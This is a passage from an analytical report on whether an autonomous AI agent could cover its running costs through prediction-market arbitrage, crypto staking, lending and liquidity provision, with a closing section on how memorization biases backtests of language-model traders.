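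However, other people can ask the same models to write similar bots. Competition would then push up the payments to builders, as it already has for sandwiching, where searchers gave up 87 percent of the value they extracted. If searchers in the "other arbitrage" category had given up the same share, they would have kept about $7 million instead of $34.3 million. An agent might do better on a new exchange or blockchain, where it could build and test a bot before many competitors arrived.

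## Mispricing that remains in prediction markets

In prediction markets, some arbitrage depends more on careful reading than on speed. A YES share pays $1 if an event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't, so one of each is always worth $1 together. A YES price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. Contracts trade separately even when their wording connects them, and traders don't always notice when two prices contradict each other.

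### Two prices that cannot both be right

Suppose one contract is on whether the home team will win a basketball game, and another is on whether it will win by at least two points. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a YES share in the second contract should never cost more than one in the first. But an agent finds someone selling YES shares in the first at 60 cents while someone else bids 63 cents for YES shares in the second. A bid of 63 cents for YES is equivalent to an offer of NO at 37 cents, so the agent buys a YES share in the first and a NO share in the second for a total of 97 cents.

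| Result | YES on a win | NO on a win by two or more | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home team wins by two or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Home team wins by one | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Home team loses | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The agent makes at least 3 cents, or 3.1 percent, before fees, without having to predict the game's result. It could lose money if only one order fills, because it would then hold an ordinary bet. At Kalshi's usual rate for accepting offers, fees on the two purchases would be about 3.3 cents, which is more than the gain.

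Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for this kind of trade in 173 professional basketball games. They found 290 opportunities, nearly all during play, with a median return of about 1 percent. Those during play typically lasted 16 seconds. In 77 percent of cases, the best prices applied to an average of only about 15 shares. A trade of that size would earn 15 cents, so 290 of them would have made about $43 in a month. The study missed some opportunities because it counted only the shares available at the best price and checked prices every four or five seconds, but an agent still could not cover its costs from basketball alone.

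### A simulation across 255,000 contracts

In *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, Shi and Zhai (2026) searched much more widely. They used the exchange's data about its contracts and analyzed the meaning of each contract's payout rules to find 1.9 million logical relations covering more than 255,000 contracts. One simple relation is that bitcoin can't end the year above $110,000 without also ending it above $100,000.

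They then converted the relations into mathematical constraints. In the basketball example, the two YES shares can pay (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). On a graph with one price on each axis, these three points form a triangle, called their convex hull, and every consistent pair of prices lies inside it. The prices (0.60, 0.63) lie outside. Shi and Zhai prove that any prices outside the hull allow arbitrage, however many contracts there are. The arbitrageur looks for the set of shares with the highest

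guaranteed profit = lowest payout in any possible outcome − cost of the shares

Twenty contracts have more than a million combinations of yes and no, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Shi and Zhai instead used integer programming, which finds the best solution when some values must be whole numbers. Exchanges face the same difficulty. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) notes that calculating consistent prices is computationally hard even for very simple sets of linked contracts.

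Shi and Zhai estimated the profits by replaying Polymarket's complete order books with a simulated arbitrageur that bought at the listed offers. It earned 3.5 percent a week after spreads and fees, reusing its capital whenever contracts paid out. At that rate, an agent that costs $24 a day to run would need $4,800 of capital to break even, and a bankroll would grow sixfold in a year. The profit would also be honest, since the agent would only be correcting inconsistent prices.

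Shi and Zhai also found that opportunities lasted longer and attracted fewer traders when the relations between contracts were harder to find and the trades cost more to carry out. A language model makes the relations much easier to find, because it can read thousands of contract rules for a few dollars.

The 3.5 percent return, however, assumes an ideal arbitrageur that buys every share on offer in every opportunity and never loses one to a competitor. A replay also can't show how market makers would change their offers if someone kept buying the mispriced ones. The return counts only portfolios that had settled, which probably leaves out many of the slowest to pay out. This matters because a 3 percent gain is worth much less if it takes a year to earn instead of a week.

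The rate would also fall once the account became too large for the available offers, although a small agent could take only the best opportunities.

### What arbitrageurs have actually earned

Estimates of how much real traders have made from arbitrage, based on transaction records, differ more than a hundredfold. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) estimated that arbitrageurs took about $40 million from Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors* (Craig, 2025) reported that the three most successful accounts made $4.2 million of that. But *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found only $291,424 for the same period.

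Most of the difference between the two studies comes from what each counted as arbitrage. Suppose an election has five candidates, and buying one YES share in every candidate costs 97 cents in total. Exactly one share will pay $1, so anyone who buys all five makes 3 cents. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases up to about half an hour apart as a single arbitrage, even if the trader left out unlikely candidates. Gebele and colleagues required the trader to complete the set within ten minutes or use a Polymarket tool that immediately converts NO shares into cash and YES shares in the remaining candidates.

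They also left out trades that combined YES and NO shares in the same contract, which made up $10.6 million of the larger estimate. Polymarket has a single order book for both, so their current prices can't contradict each other. Gebele and colleagues compared the two sides across 308 million messages over one week and found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attributed to errors in the data feed.

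The smaller estimate is better evidence of nearly riskless profit. The larger one probably includes many trades that carried some risk, though such trades could still cover an agent's costs. Neither estimate sets an upper limit on profit from the strategy that Shi and Zhai simulated, because Gebele and colleagues did not examine links between separate events, and Saguillo and colleagues examined only some of them.

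Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million in profit across their full sample, which runs from Polymarket's early years to early 2026. Conversions produced 97 percent of it, and ten accounts made about 75 percent of the conversion profits. Those accounts averaged roughly $80,000 each over about two years, several times the cost of running an agent at $24 a day. The total excludes $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes in December 2025, because those trades looked more like coordinated transfers than arbitrage.

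Traders made only $32,283 by buying complete sets and waiting for the result, even though prices often allowed a profit. In a sample of order books from April and May 2026, mispricings that the conversion tool could not correct appeared 2,098 times, while those it could correct appeared 36 times. Of 624 episodes whose length Gebele and colleagues examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, so even a slow agent would have had time to act. Many of these mispricings were probably not worth the wait. A set that costs 98 cents returns 2 percent, but if the election is 200 days away, that is less than 4 percent a year.

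### Reading the rules correctly

An agent that misreads a contract may mistake a risky bet for a riskless one and place it. Saguillo and colleagues used a small open model to check 46,360 pairs of contracts on the 2024 US elections for links between the two contracts. It labeled 1,576 pairs as dependent, and an automatic check reduced these to 374. The researchers read all 374 and found that only 13 qualified for arbitrage. The model had, for example, confused the popular vote with the electoral college and Senate elections with House elections.

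Current models are far more capable and would make fewer such mistakes. But a model that reads the contracts correctly can still write an incorrect program. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of turning prediction-market strategies into code, warns that programs can run without errors while reversing the outcomes. In the basketball example, an agent with that bug might buy YES shares in both contracts and lose its whole stake if the home team lost.

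Sometimes a market's rules are unclear. On Polymarket, someone proposes a result, and if others dispute it, holders of a token called UMA vote on the answer. Saguillo and colleagues describe a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship that could accept only one winner, although the organizers declared two. In the 97-cent trade, a 3 percent chance of losing everything to an unexpected ruling would eliminate the expected gain.

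The danger is greater when the two contracts are on different exchanges, because the exchanges may define the same event differently or settle it by different procedures. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, found that equivalent contracts kept different prices on different platforms even when trading was heavy. They attribute this to the lack of an automated way to prove that two contracts describe the same event. An agent that reads legal wording well could profit from some of these differences, but it would have to hold both contracts until they settled.

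### Forecasting better than the price

An agent could also bet on its own forecasts. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecast's score reflects both unavoidable uncertainty and the forecaster's error. A good score doesn't guarantee a profit. If the true probability is 61 percent and traders can buy at 62 cents or sell at 58, an agent that forecasts 61 percent is more accurate than the 60-cent midpoint but has no profitable trade.

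An agent could also profit while being less accurate than the market overall. Suppose the price is exactly right in 90 of 100 contracts, and the agent is off by 10 percentage points in each of those. In the other ten, the agent is exactly right and the price is off by 15 points. The agent's average squared error is four times the market's, but if it bets only when it disagrees with the price by at least 15 points, it averages 15 cents of profit a share before costs. Real agents can't tell this reliably when they are right to disagree with the price, especially when the person on the other side of the trade might have inside information.

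*AIA Forecaster* (Alur et al., 2025) describes a system that combines news searches with several forecasts by language models. The system matched expert human forecasters on a standard set of questions, but was less accurate than the market price on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the system had some information that traders had missed. This is encouraging for a trading agent, especially as models have improved in the year since, but it doesn't show that the extra accuracy would have earned more than the spread cost.

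Live trading tests don't always show whether an agent could profit from mispricing. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models current news and the prices of ten Polymarket contracts for 50 days, but did not simulate how orders would fill. This matters because spreads can be large. Dubach (2026) found that among the least likely tenth of Polymarket contracts, half the spread was between 6.5 and 9 percent of the price. At those spreads, an agent would pay about 5.4 cents for a share with a midpoint of 5 cents, so its forecast would have to be above about 5.4 percent before it could expect to profit.

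Language models also give inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for the probabilities that stock returns would fall in various ranges, then calculated how much a trader could make by exploiting the inconsistencies. These were common, often large, and worse when the questions had many logical connections. Other traders could therefore make arbitrage profits from an agent that offered to trade at its own forecasts. Such an agent should use ordinary software to check that its probabilities are consistent.

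Traders can spot some pricing errors without forecasting the outcome. Bettors often pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found this bias across more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar.

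At a return of 0.83 percent, an agent would have to buy about $2,900 of favorites a day to earn $24. If the contracts took a week to pay out, the agent would need about $20,000 in capital. But the bias is not a dependable source of income, because the pattern depends on how Rivero-Wildemauwe weights the data. When related contracts count as one event, buying long shots makes money instead of losing it. Accounts that had regularly bought favorites in the past also did worse than others.

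### What happens when more agents arrive

In September 2026 the American broker Public introduced agents that trade on Kalshi. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a customer explains a strategy in plain English and the agent turns it into fixed rules. The customer must approve these rules, and the agent can't trade outside them. These agents won't search for new opportunities on their own, but customers could use them to compete for well-known ones.

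They might also make the market more profitable for better agents, if many of their customers choose bad strategies. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's volume at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Parlays, which pay only if several events all happen, made up about $68 billion of that. A parlay can't be more likely than any of the events in it, so each one gives an agent another price to check for contradictions with the prices of those events.

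Exchanges could remove some of the contradictions themselves, as *The Extent of Price Misalignment* (2012) suggested. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype that would let Polymarket traders convert shares in the opposite direction too. Traders could then profit immediately from the mispricings that now require them to wait, which would probably make those mispricings as rare as the others.

Competition has already reduced the profits from the existing conversion tool. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026, a drop of 92 percent overall. If the 3.5 percent weekly return fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.28 percent a week, or 16 percent a year. An agent costing $24 a day would then need about $60,000 in capital to break even, instead of $4,800.

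## What staking, lending and providing liquidity pay

An agent can also earn money on crypto without finding mispriced contracts or predicting prices. It can stake coins, lend them, or deposit them in an automated market maker, all of which take almost no work.

### Staking

Ethereum relies on validators to add blocks and check one another's work. Each validator locks up some ether, the network's currency, as a deposit that it can lose if it breaks the rules. This is called staking. In return, validators receive newly created ether and part of the fees users pay, including the money arbitrage bots bid for a place in a block. Running a validator takes at least 32 ether, or $64,000 if one ether costs $2,000. An agent with less can join a pool, which keeps a share of the rewards.

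Staking ether paid an average of 2.63 percent a year in the third quarter of 2026, before such fees, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). Validators held 35.9 percent of all ether at the end of September.

Most of the return from staking comes from diluting people who own ether and don't stake it. The Block's *Ethereum, Solana and Avalanche get busier and cheaper* puts new issuance at 93 percent of Ethereum's staking rewards in the second quarter. If that proportion held in the third, rewards were adding about 0.9 percent a year to the supply. Someone who staked would then have 2.63 percent more ether after a year but only a 1.7 percent larger share of the total, while the share of someone who didn't stake would shrink by 0.9 percent. These figures ignore the part of transaction fees that Ethereum destroys.

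Higher yields on other networks can be misleading for the same reason. Solana paid stakers an annual rate of 6.25 percent in the second quarter, but Bitwise (2026), an investment firm, found that holders had staked 68 percent of its coins. If all the rewards were new coins, the supply grew by about 4.3 percent a year, and a staker's share of it grew by 1.9 percent.

Ethereum's yield also falls as more people stake. It was 2.84 percent in the second quarter, though part of the decline since then came from lower transaction fees. Blockdaemon's *July 2026 Ethereum Report* (2026) describes a draft proposal to gradually reduce the issuance of new ether and end it once validators hold 60.25 million, about 16 million more than in September. Stakers would then receive only fees, which were worth about 0.2 percent a year in the second quarter.

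### Lending

Lenders on a blockchain mostly lend stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. On Aave, the largest decentralized lending platform, depositors put them into a shared pool. Many borrowers want dollars without selling their crypto, and some use the dollars to buy more crypto. A borrower might post $1,500 of ether as collateral to borrow $1,000 from the pool. If the price of ether falls too far, bots can liquidate the loan. Aave had $11.9 billion in outstanding loans on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026).

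Borrowers' interest pays the depositors, after the platform takes its cut:

depositor's rate = borrower's rate × share of the pool on loan × (1 − platform's cut)

Depositors in a lending pool earn 3.6 percent if 80 percent of the pool is on loan, borrowers pay 5 percent interest and the platform keeps a tenth of that interest. The borrowing rate rises automatically as the pool runs low. The platform can also change its cut. NewsBTC's *Aave Proposal Targets $3.5M in Added Annual Revenue Through Reserve-Factor Changes* (2026) describes a plan to send more of the interest to Aave's treasury.

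In late November 2026, deposits of the stablecoin USDC earned about 3.03 percent in Aave's main Ethereum market. Deposits on Fluid, a smaller rival, averaged 7.32 percent over 30 days. EconoTimes' *Fluid’s USD Coin (USDC) Yield Averaged 7.32% Over 30 Days* (2026) attributes Fluid's high rate partly to large holders of bitcoin and ether borrowing against their coins, and warns that the rate could drop if a few of them repaid. In the third quarter, Fluid averaged 4.93 percent and Aave 3.41 percent. A lending market on the Hyperliquid network paid 2.75 percent on USDC and 1.54 percent on the stablecoin USDT, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Lending Market Shows $1.6 Billion Gap Between Supplied Assets and Borrowing* (2026).

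Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, paid more than most of these. Eastmoney's *US Treasury Auctions Government Debt* (2026, in Chinese) reports a rate of 4.06 percent on three-month bills auctioned in early November. The Treasury quotes that rate as a discount from the bill's final value, so the buyer earns about 4.16 percent a year on the money invested. TreasuryDirect's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) lists the equivalent figure for June as 3.725 percent.

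Aave depositors were therefore earning about 1.1 percentage points less than holders of Treasury bills while taking more risk. Some probably accept this because they want to keep their money on a blockchain, and an agent without a brokerage account may have no choice. Aave's savings app advertises a base rate of 6 percent and up to 7.25 percent with bonuses, according to CoinLab's *Aave Labs opens its savings app to the public* (2026). That is at least twice what Aave's main USDC market pays, so the difference has to come from a subsidy or from other, possibly riskier, lending.

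### Depositing in an automated market maker

Anyone can become a liquidity provider by depositing a pair of assets in an automated market maker. Liquidity providers receive part of the fee on every trade, but the pool sells whichever asset is rising and buys whichever is falling, which reduces their returns.

Take a constant-product pool, like the two in the earlier arbitrage example, that holds x tokens and y dollars. Before fees, every trade must leave

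x × y = k

Someone who buys a very small number of tokens pays y ÷ x dollars for each, so that ratio is the pool's price, p. Combining the two equations gives the holdings at any price:

x = √(k ÷ p) and y = √(k × p)

The tokens are worth p × x, which also equals √(k × p), so half the pool's value is always in each asset and the total is 2√(k × p). If the price changes by a factor of r, the pool's value changes by a factor of √r. Someone who had simply kept the original assets would have the same dollars and tokens worth r times as much, so their wealth would change by a factor of (1 + r) ÷ 2. Dividing one by the other gives the pool's result relative to holding:

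2√r ÷ (1 + r) − 1

Suppose an agent deposits $5,000 and 2.5 tokens worth $2,000 each. If the token's price doubles, the agent's share of the pool becomes about 1.77 tokens and $7,071, worth $14,142 in total. The original assets would have been worth $15,000, so the agent is $858, or 5.7 percent, worse off than if it had kept them. The shortfall would also be 5.7 percent if the price halved, and 20 percent if it quadrupled.

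Traders call this impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to where it started. Fees can outweigh it when prices move little. *From Impermanent Loss to Sustainable Gain* (2026) finds that liquidity providers make a net gain when trades are small enough.

### What depositors lose to arbitrage

Impermanent loss compares only the first price with the last, so it leaves out losses from price moves in between. Suppose the token in the example rises 1 percent to $2,020 on a large exchange. The pool still offers it at $2,000, so an arbitrage bot buys until the pool's price catches up. The agent's share of the pool sells about $25 worth of tokens at an average of $2,010, losing about 12 cents compared with selling them at $2,020 on the exchange. If the price then falls back to $2,000, the pool buys the tokens back at an average of $2,010, and the agent loses another 12 cents.

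The agent now has exactly what it started with, so its impermanent loss is zero. But someone who had made the same trades at market prices would be 25 cents richer. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues named this shortfall loss-versus-rebalancing in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022).

Its size follows from the constant-product rule. When the price moves by a small fraction ε, the pool trades about ε ÷ 4 of its total value at an average price that is ε ÷ 2 worse than the market's. The loss is the product of the two, or ε² ÷ 8 of the pool. Added up over a year, the squared price moves equal the token's variance, σ², which gives

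yearly loss ÷ value of the pool = σ² ÷ 8

At 60 percent volatility, the loss is 0.36 ÷ 8, or 4.5 percent a year. An agent with $10,000 in the pool would lose about $1.23 a day. At 30 percent volatility, the loss would be 1.1 percent a year. Pools that hold unequal amounts of the two assets lose less. Under the general formula in *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026), a pool with 80 percent of its value in the token would lose 2.9 percent a year at 60 percent volatility.

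A pool with a 0.3 percent trading fee needs yearly trading volume of 15 times its value to recover a 4.5 percent loss. With a 0.05 percent fee, it needs 90 times its value. The formula slightly overstates the loss because it assumes that arbitrageurs correct every tiny price difference. In practice they wait until the difference exceeds the fee, and they pay the fee too.

### Whether real liquidity providers profit

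Older studies of liquidity provision mostly found losses. *Active Liquidity On Chain* (2026) summarizes several that found liquidity providers on Uniswap, the largest group of automated market makers, generally did worse than if they had held their assets. In another study, Robin Fritsch and Andrea Canidio found that providers' losses to arbitrage often exceeded the fees they earned.

*Not All LPs Are Equal* (Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the newest detailed data. The researchers, from Columbia University and the company that develops Uniswap, examined heavily traded pools on three blockchains from February to November 2025. They used Binance prices 15 seconds after each trade to value what the pool received and what it gave up. A positive difference means that fees exceeded the short-term loss to better-informed traders.

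They also separated passive providers from active ones, who put money in and take it out within 20 seconds. Of the three main Uniswap versions in use, version 2 spreads each deposit across all prices, while versions 3 and 4 let providers choose a price range. Choosing a range earns them more fees per dollar while the price stays inside it, but also exposes them to larger arbitrage losses. The table shows the passive providers' results in basis points of the amount traded.

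| Uniswap version | Trading fee | Pools with a gain | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 5 of 5 | +9.3 to +21.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 of 4 | −0.9 to +2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 of 11 | −1.5 to −0.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 1 of 4 | −3.0 to +0.02 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 of 10 | −3.1 to −0.4 |

Passive providers lost money in all 21 pools with a 5-basis-point fee, and in 12 of them the loss was too large for noise to explain. The five version 2 pools look much better. Together they made about $2.1 million in ten months, although two of the five results were too noisy to rule out a loss. The version 3 pool for ether and USDC on Ethereum with a 5-basis-point fee lost $5.4 million.

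These results are per dollar traded, so the return on a deposit depends on the pool's trading volume relative to its deposits. If a pool's daily volume equals its deposits, a loss of 1.5 basis points per dollar traded adds up to about 5.5 percent a year. A version 2 pool that earns 9.3 basis points but has a daily volume of only a twentieth of its deposits would return 1.7 percent a year. The figures also exclude network fees and ordinary changes in the assets' prices, which can easily be larger.

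Active providers often did better at the expense of passive ones. Some add money just before a large trade and withdraw it right after, which earns them a share of the fee while leaving little time for the price to move. Sadeghi and colleagues cite an analysis showing that this can reduce passive providers' profit per trade by up to 44 percent. An agent could write a program to do the same, but it would again be competing with fast bots. The version 2 pools are a more realistic choice for a slow agent, though new deposits would spread the same fees across more money.

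### Risks that the advertised yield leaves out

The biggest risk in staking is usually the price of the coin. Smith (2026), in *$10,000 in Grayscale's Ethereum Staking ETF Became $5,328 in Six Months*, describes a fund that holds and stakes ether. A $10,000 investment in it lost $4,672 in the six months to June 2026, while staking rewards at 2.63 percent a year would have come to about $130. By the end of that period, an agent would have needed to sell almost twice as much ether to pay the same dollar bill. It could bet against ether with a perpetual future to cancel out the price risk, but a sharp rise in price could then liquidate that position.

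The network also penalizes validators, taking a small amount of ether when they are offline and more of their deposit if they sign contradictory messages. These penalties have been rare, and a pool spreads them across many depositors.

Stablecoin lenders avoid most of this price risk, as long as the stablecoin keeps its value. USDC fell to about 87 cents in March 2023, when a bank holding some of its reserves failed, and recovered within days. Depositors were earning nearly 20 percent a year on TerraUSD until shortly before it collapsed in May 2022, and it never recovered. In early December 2026, ASPERN's *Yields by asset*, a site that tracks investments on blockchains, showed the stablecoin apxUSD trading 16.5 percent below a dollar. A loss of that size would wipe out more than five years of interest at Aave's rate.

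Attackers sometimes find a flaw in a lending program and empty it. One took about $197 million from the platform Euler in March 2023 but later returned most of it. Loans can also go bad without an attack. Some are made through vaults, which are pools whose managers choose the loans. ASPERN counted $2.7 billion in 22 vaults that were lending into markets it considered impaired, and $8.85 billion in the other vaults it tracked. The affected depositors may still recover much of their money, so these figures don't give a yearly rate of loss.

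Fluid pays 7.32 percent, about 3 points more than Treasury bills. If the chance of losing the whole deposit is above roughly 3 percent a year, the bills return more on average. Aave would return less than the bills even with no chance of loss.

Deposits can also become unavailable when an agent needs them. EconoTimes reported that on November 29, a pool on the lending platform Dolomite had about $105 million in deposits but less than $10 available to withdraw, because borrowers had taken nearly everything. Three positions accounted for more than 99 percent of the borrowing. An agent with all its money in that pool could not have paid for its server, even if every loan was eventually repaid.

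Some platforms increase their advertised yields by paying rewards in their own tokens. Suppose a pool offers 20 percent a year, of which 15 points come in a new token. If the token loses 80 percent of its value before the agent sells, the return falls to 8 percent. Selling the rewards every day would reduce this risk, but an agent with a small deposit might spend most of them on network fees.

### What different amounts would earn

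The table shows a year's income at these rates if nothing goes wrong. Automated market makers are missing because their returns vary too much between pools to give a typical figure.

| Where the money is | Yearly rate | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum staking | 2.63% | $26 | $263 | $2,630 |
| USDC on Aave | 3.03% | $30 | $303 | $3,030 |
| Three-month Treasury bills | 4.16% | $42 | $416 | $4,160 |
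| USDC on Fluid | 7.32% | $73 | $732 | $7,320 |

An agent that lends or stakes has few decisions to make. Checking its deposits once a day with an inexpensive model would cost about $7 a year at the prices Barton and colleagues measured, and a small server at $10 a month would bring the total to $127. The break-even formula gives a minimum deposit of about $4,200 on Aave. An agent with $10,000 there would have $176 left over each year. With $1,000, it couldn't pay for the server at any of the rates in the table.

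The income would not pay for much other activity. An agent that cost a dollar an hour to run continuously would need to deposit about $289,000 on Aave to cover that cost, or $120,000 on Fluid if the rate there stayed at 7.32 percent.

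## Historical simulations, and how to tell skill from luck or memory

To earn more than the interest on its deposits, an agent needs a trading strategy, and the cheapest way to test one is a backtest, a simulation of how it would have performed on past data. The simulator starts at a past date and shows the agent only the prices and news from before then. It fills the agent's orders at the next recorded price, subtracts fees and moves on to the next day. A computer can simulate ten years of trading in an afternoon without risking any money.

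Much of the published research on language models as traders relies on backtests. These tests are less trustworthy for language models than for ordinary trading programs, which can use only the data they receive.

### What the model already knows

A language model's training data includes much of what people later wrote about the simulated period. In a backtest that starts in January 2020, a model trained on text up to 2025 may have learned that a pandemic shut down much of the world economy two months later, and that Nvidia's shares then rose more than twentyfold in five years. Even if it can't recall exact prices, a vague association between a company's name and success is enough to steer it toward shares that went on to do well. This error is a form of look-ahead bias. It disappears in live trading because the training data can't describe events that haven't happened yet.

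Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured this kind of memory in *The Memorization Problem*. Models could recall the exact values of some economic and market figures from before their training cutoff, the date their training text ends. Telling them to ignore anything after the simulated date did not solve the problem. The models were also good at identifying the company a text described, even with its name removed.

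*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a model saw only a stock's label and numbers calculated from its past prices and trading volume. When the label was the ticker of the oil company PetroChina, the model described the stock as a defensive blue chip and decided to buy more. When the same numbers appeared under a made-up label, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

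A model's memory of its training period doesn't always improve backtest results. When Glasserman and Lin (2024) had a model score news headlines from that period, trading on the scores worked better if they had first removed the companies' names, especially for large companies. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its scoring of the news. By contrast, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, suggests that the bias from memory is probably worse for large companies, because people have written so much about them. A backtest can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and no standard discount will correct it.

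One remedy is to train models only on text from before the simulated date, as He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. When they used their models to predict the next day's share returns from news, the resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio similar to that of a portfolio based on ordinary models, so look-ahead bias seemed modest in that task. But their models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and this method can't measure how well a leading model would trade.

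### Hiding names and dates

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove the effect of memory from a simulation without retraining the models. Their test, KTD-FIN, published in May 2026, uses the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each agent starts with 1 million yuan, about $140,000, and can look up prices, trading volumes and statistics based on them, but not news or company accounts. It submits orders once a day, and the simulator fills them at the next day's opening price. Buying costs 5 basis points and selling costs 15.

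The test has four levels of masking. At the strictest level, a company might appear as "asset_0006" and a date as "day 12". The harness translates the agent's requests into real names and dates, fetches the data, and masks the results again without changing the numbers. Zhu and colleagues compared the reasons that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave at each level.

| Level | Company names | Dates | What the model's reasons mentioned |
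|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real | Brands, industries and particular past events |
| Date-blind | Real | Hidden | Brands and industries |
| Stock-blind | Hidden | Real | Vague remarks about valuation |
| Blinded | Hidden | Hidden | Only rankings, returns and volatility |

Names evidently triggered more of the model's memory than dates did. In another version of the test, the model received a list of companies but no market data. When it could see real names, it still traded, relying on memory, and had a median loss of 0.16 percent. It kept all its money in cash when the names were hidden.

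Over ten periods of about two months each, three other models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0) had median returns 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points higher with real names and dates than with both hidden. If that advantage were steady, it would add roughly 6 to 8 points a year. Step-3.5-Flash did 0.3 points worse with real names. Some of the three models' advantage may have been legitimate, since a live agent would know that PetroChina sells oil. Masking removes such useful knowledge along with knowledge of the future, so it can underestimate what an agent would earn.

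To test the disguise, Zhu and colleagues gave ten models the masked data for 200 stock-date pairs and asked them to identify the stock and the date. The best models named the right company 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for random guessing. No model got both the company (in its top five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) right more than 1.5 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues consider the remaining leak negligible, but some models did much better than chance at parts of the task. GLM-5.1 guessed 16 percent of the dates to within seven trading days, compared with 1.9 percent for random guessing. A trading agent also sees the same disguised companies every day, which could give it more clues than a single snapshot. Still, an agent that can rarely name a company has little opportunity to use what it remembers about that company's future.

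### Where an 85 percent return came from

In the main comparison, ten models traded from January 2024 to April 10, 2026, with names and dates hidden. The index gained 36.9 percent over those 27 months. Five models beat it, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.3 percent.

Zhu and colleagues then worked out where the returns came from. For each day, they used a statistical regression to split every stock's return into three parts:

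stock's return = market part + style part + remainder

The market part is the same for every stock. The style part depends on nine characteristics, such as whether the stock has recently risen or has large price swings. Suppose the market part is 1 percent on a day when stocks that have recently risen earn an extra 0.6 percent. If one of those stocks rises 2.1 percent, the remaining 0.5 percent is specific to that company. An agent that owned the stock gets credit for choosing it well, in proportion to the size of its holding.

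The table shows the results in percentage points. The parts don't add up to the total return, partly because the total is the median of several runs while the parts are averages. The parts also appear to leave out compounding.

| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
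| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

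Qwen beat the index because it favored kinds of stocks that did well in this period. Its choice of individual companies slightly reduced its return. As a group, the models leaned toward stocks that had recently risen, were close to their highest price of the past year and had large price swings. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection, and its gain of 0.2 points over 27 months is too small to matter.

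The 85.3 percent return could go toward an agent's running costs even if none of it was alpha. With a $10,000 bankroll, it would have brought in $8,530 over 27 months, enough to run an agent that decides once a day but less than half the cost of running one continuously at a dollar an hour. However, a simple program could buy recent winners without calling a model.

The four worst models also traded the most. Gemini and GLM bought and sold stocks worth about 100 times their portfolios each year. At an average of 10 basis points, trading would cost them about 10 percent of the portfolio annually, much as it did for the households Barber and Odean studied.

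Zhu and colleagues tested 18 conventional machine-learning models on the same market. The models were trained only on earlier price data, so they could not have memorized the test period. Fourteen of them beat the index. The best gained 86.6 percent, about as much as Qwen, but its largest drawdown was 7.4 percent, compared with Qwen's 24.5 percent. Each took less than about four hours to train on a single AI chip. A capable agent could train such a model itself and use it to choose trades, which might be a better use of the agent's abilities than picking stocks directly. However, the best of 18 models probably benefited from some luck, and any trader can train one.

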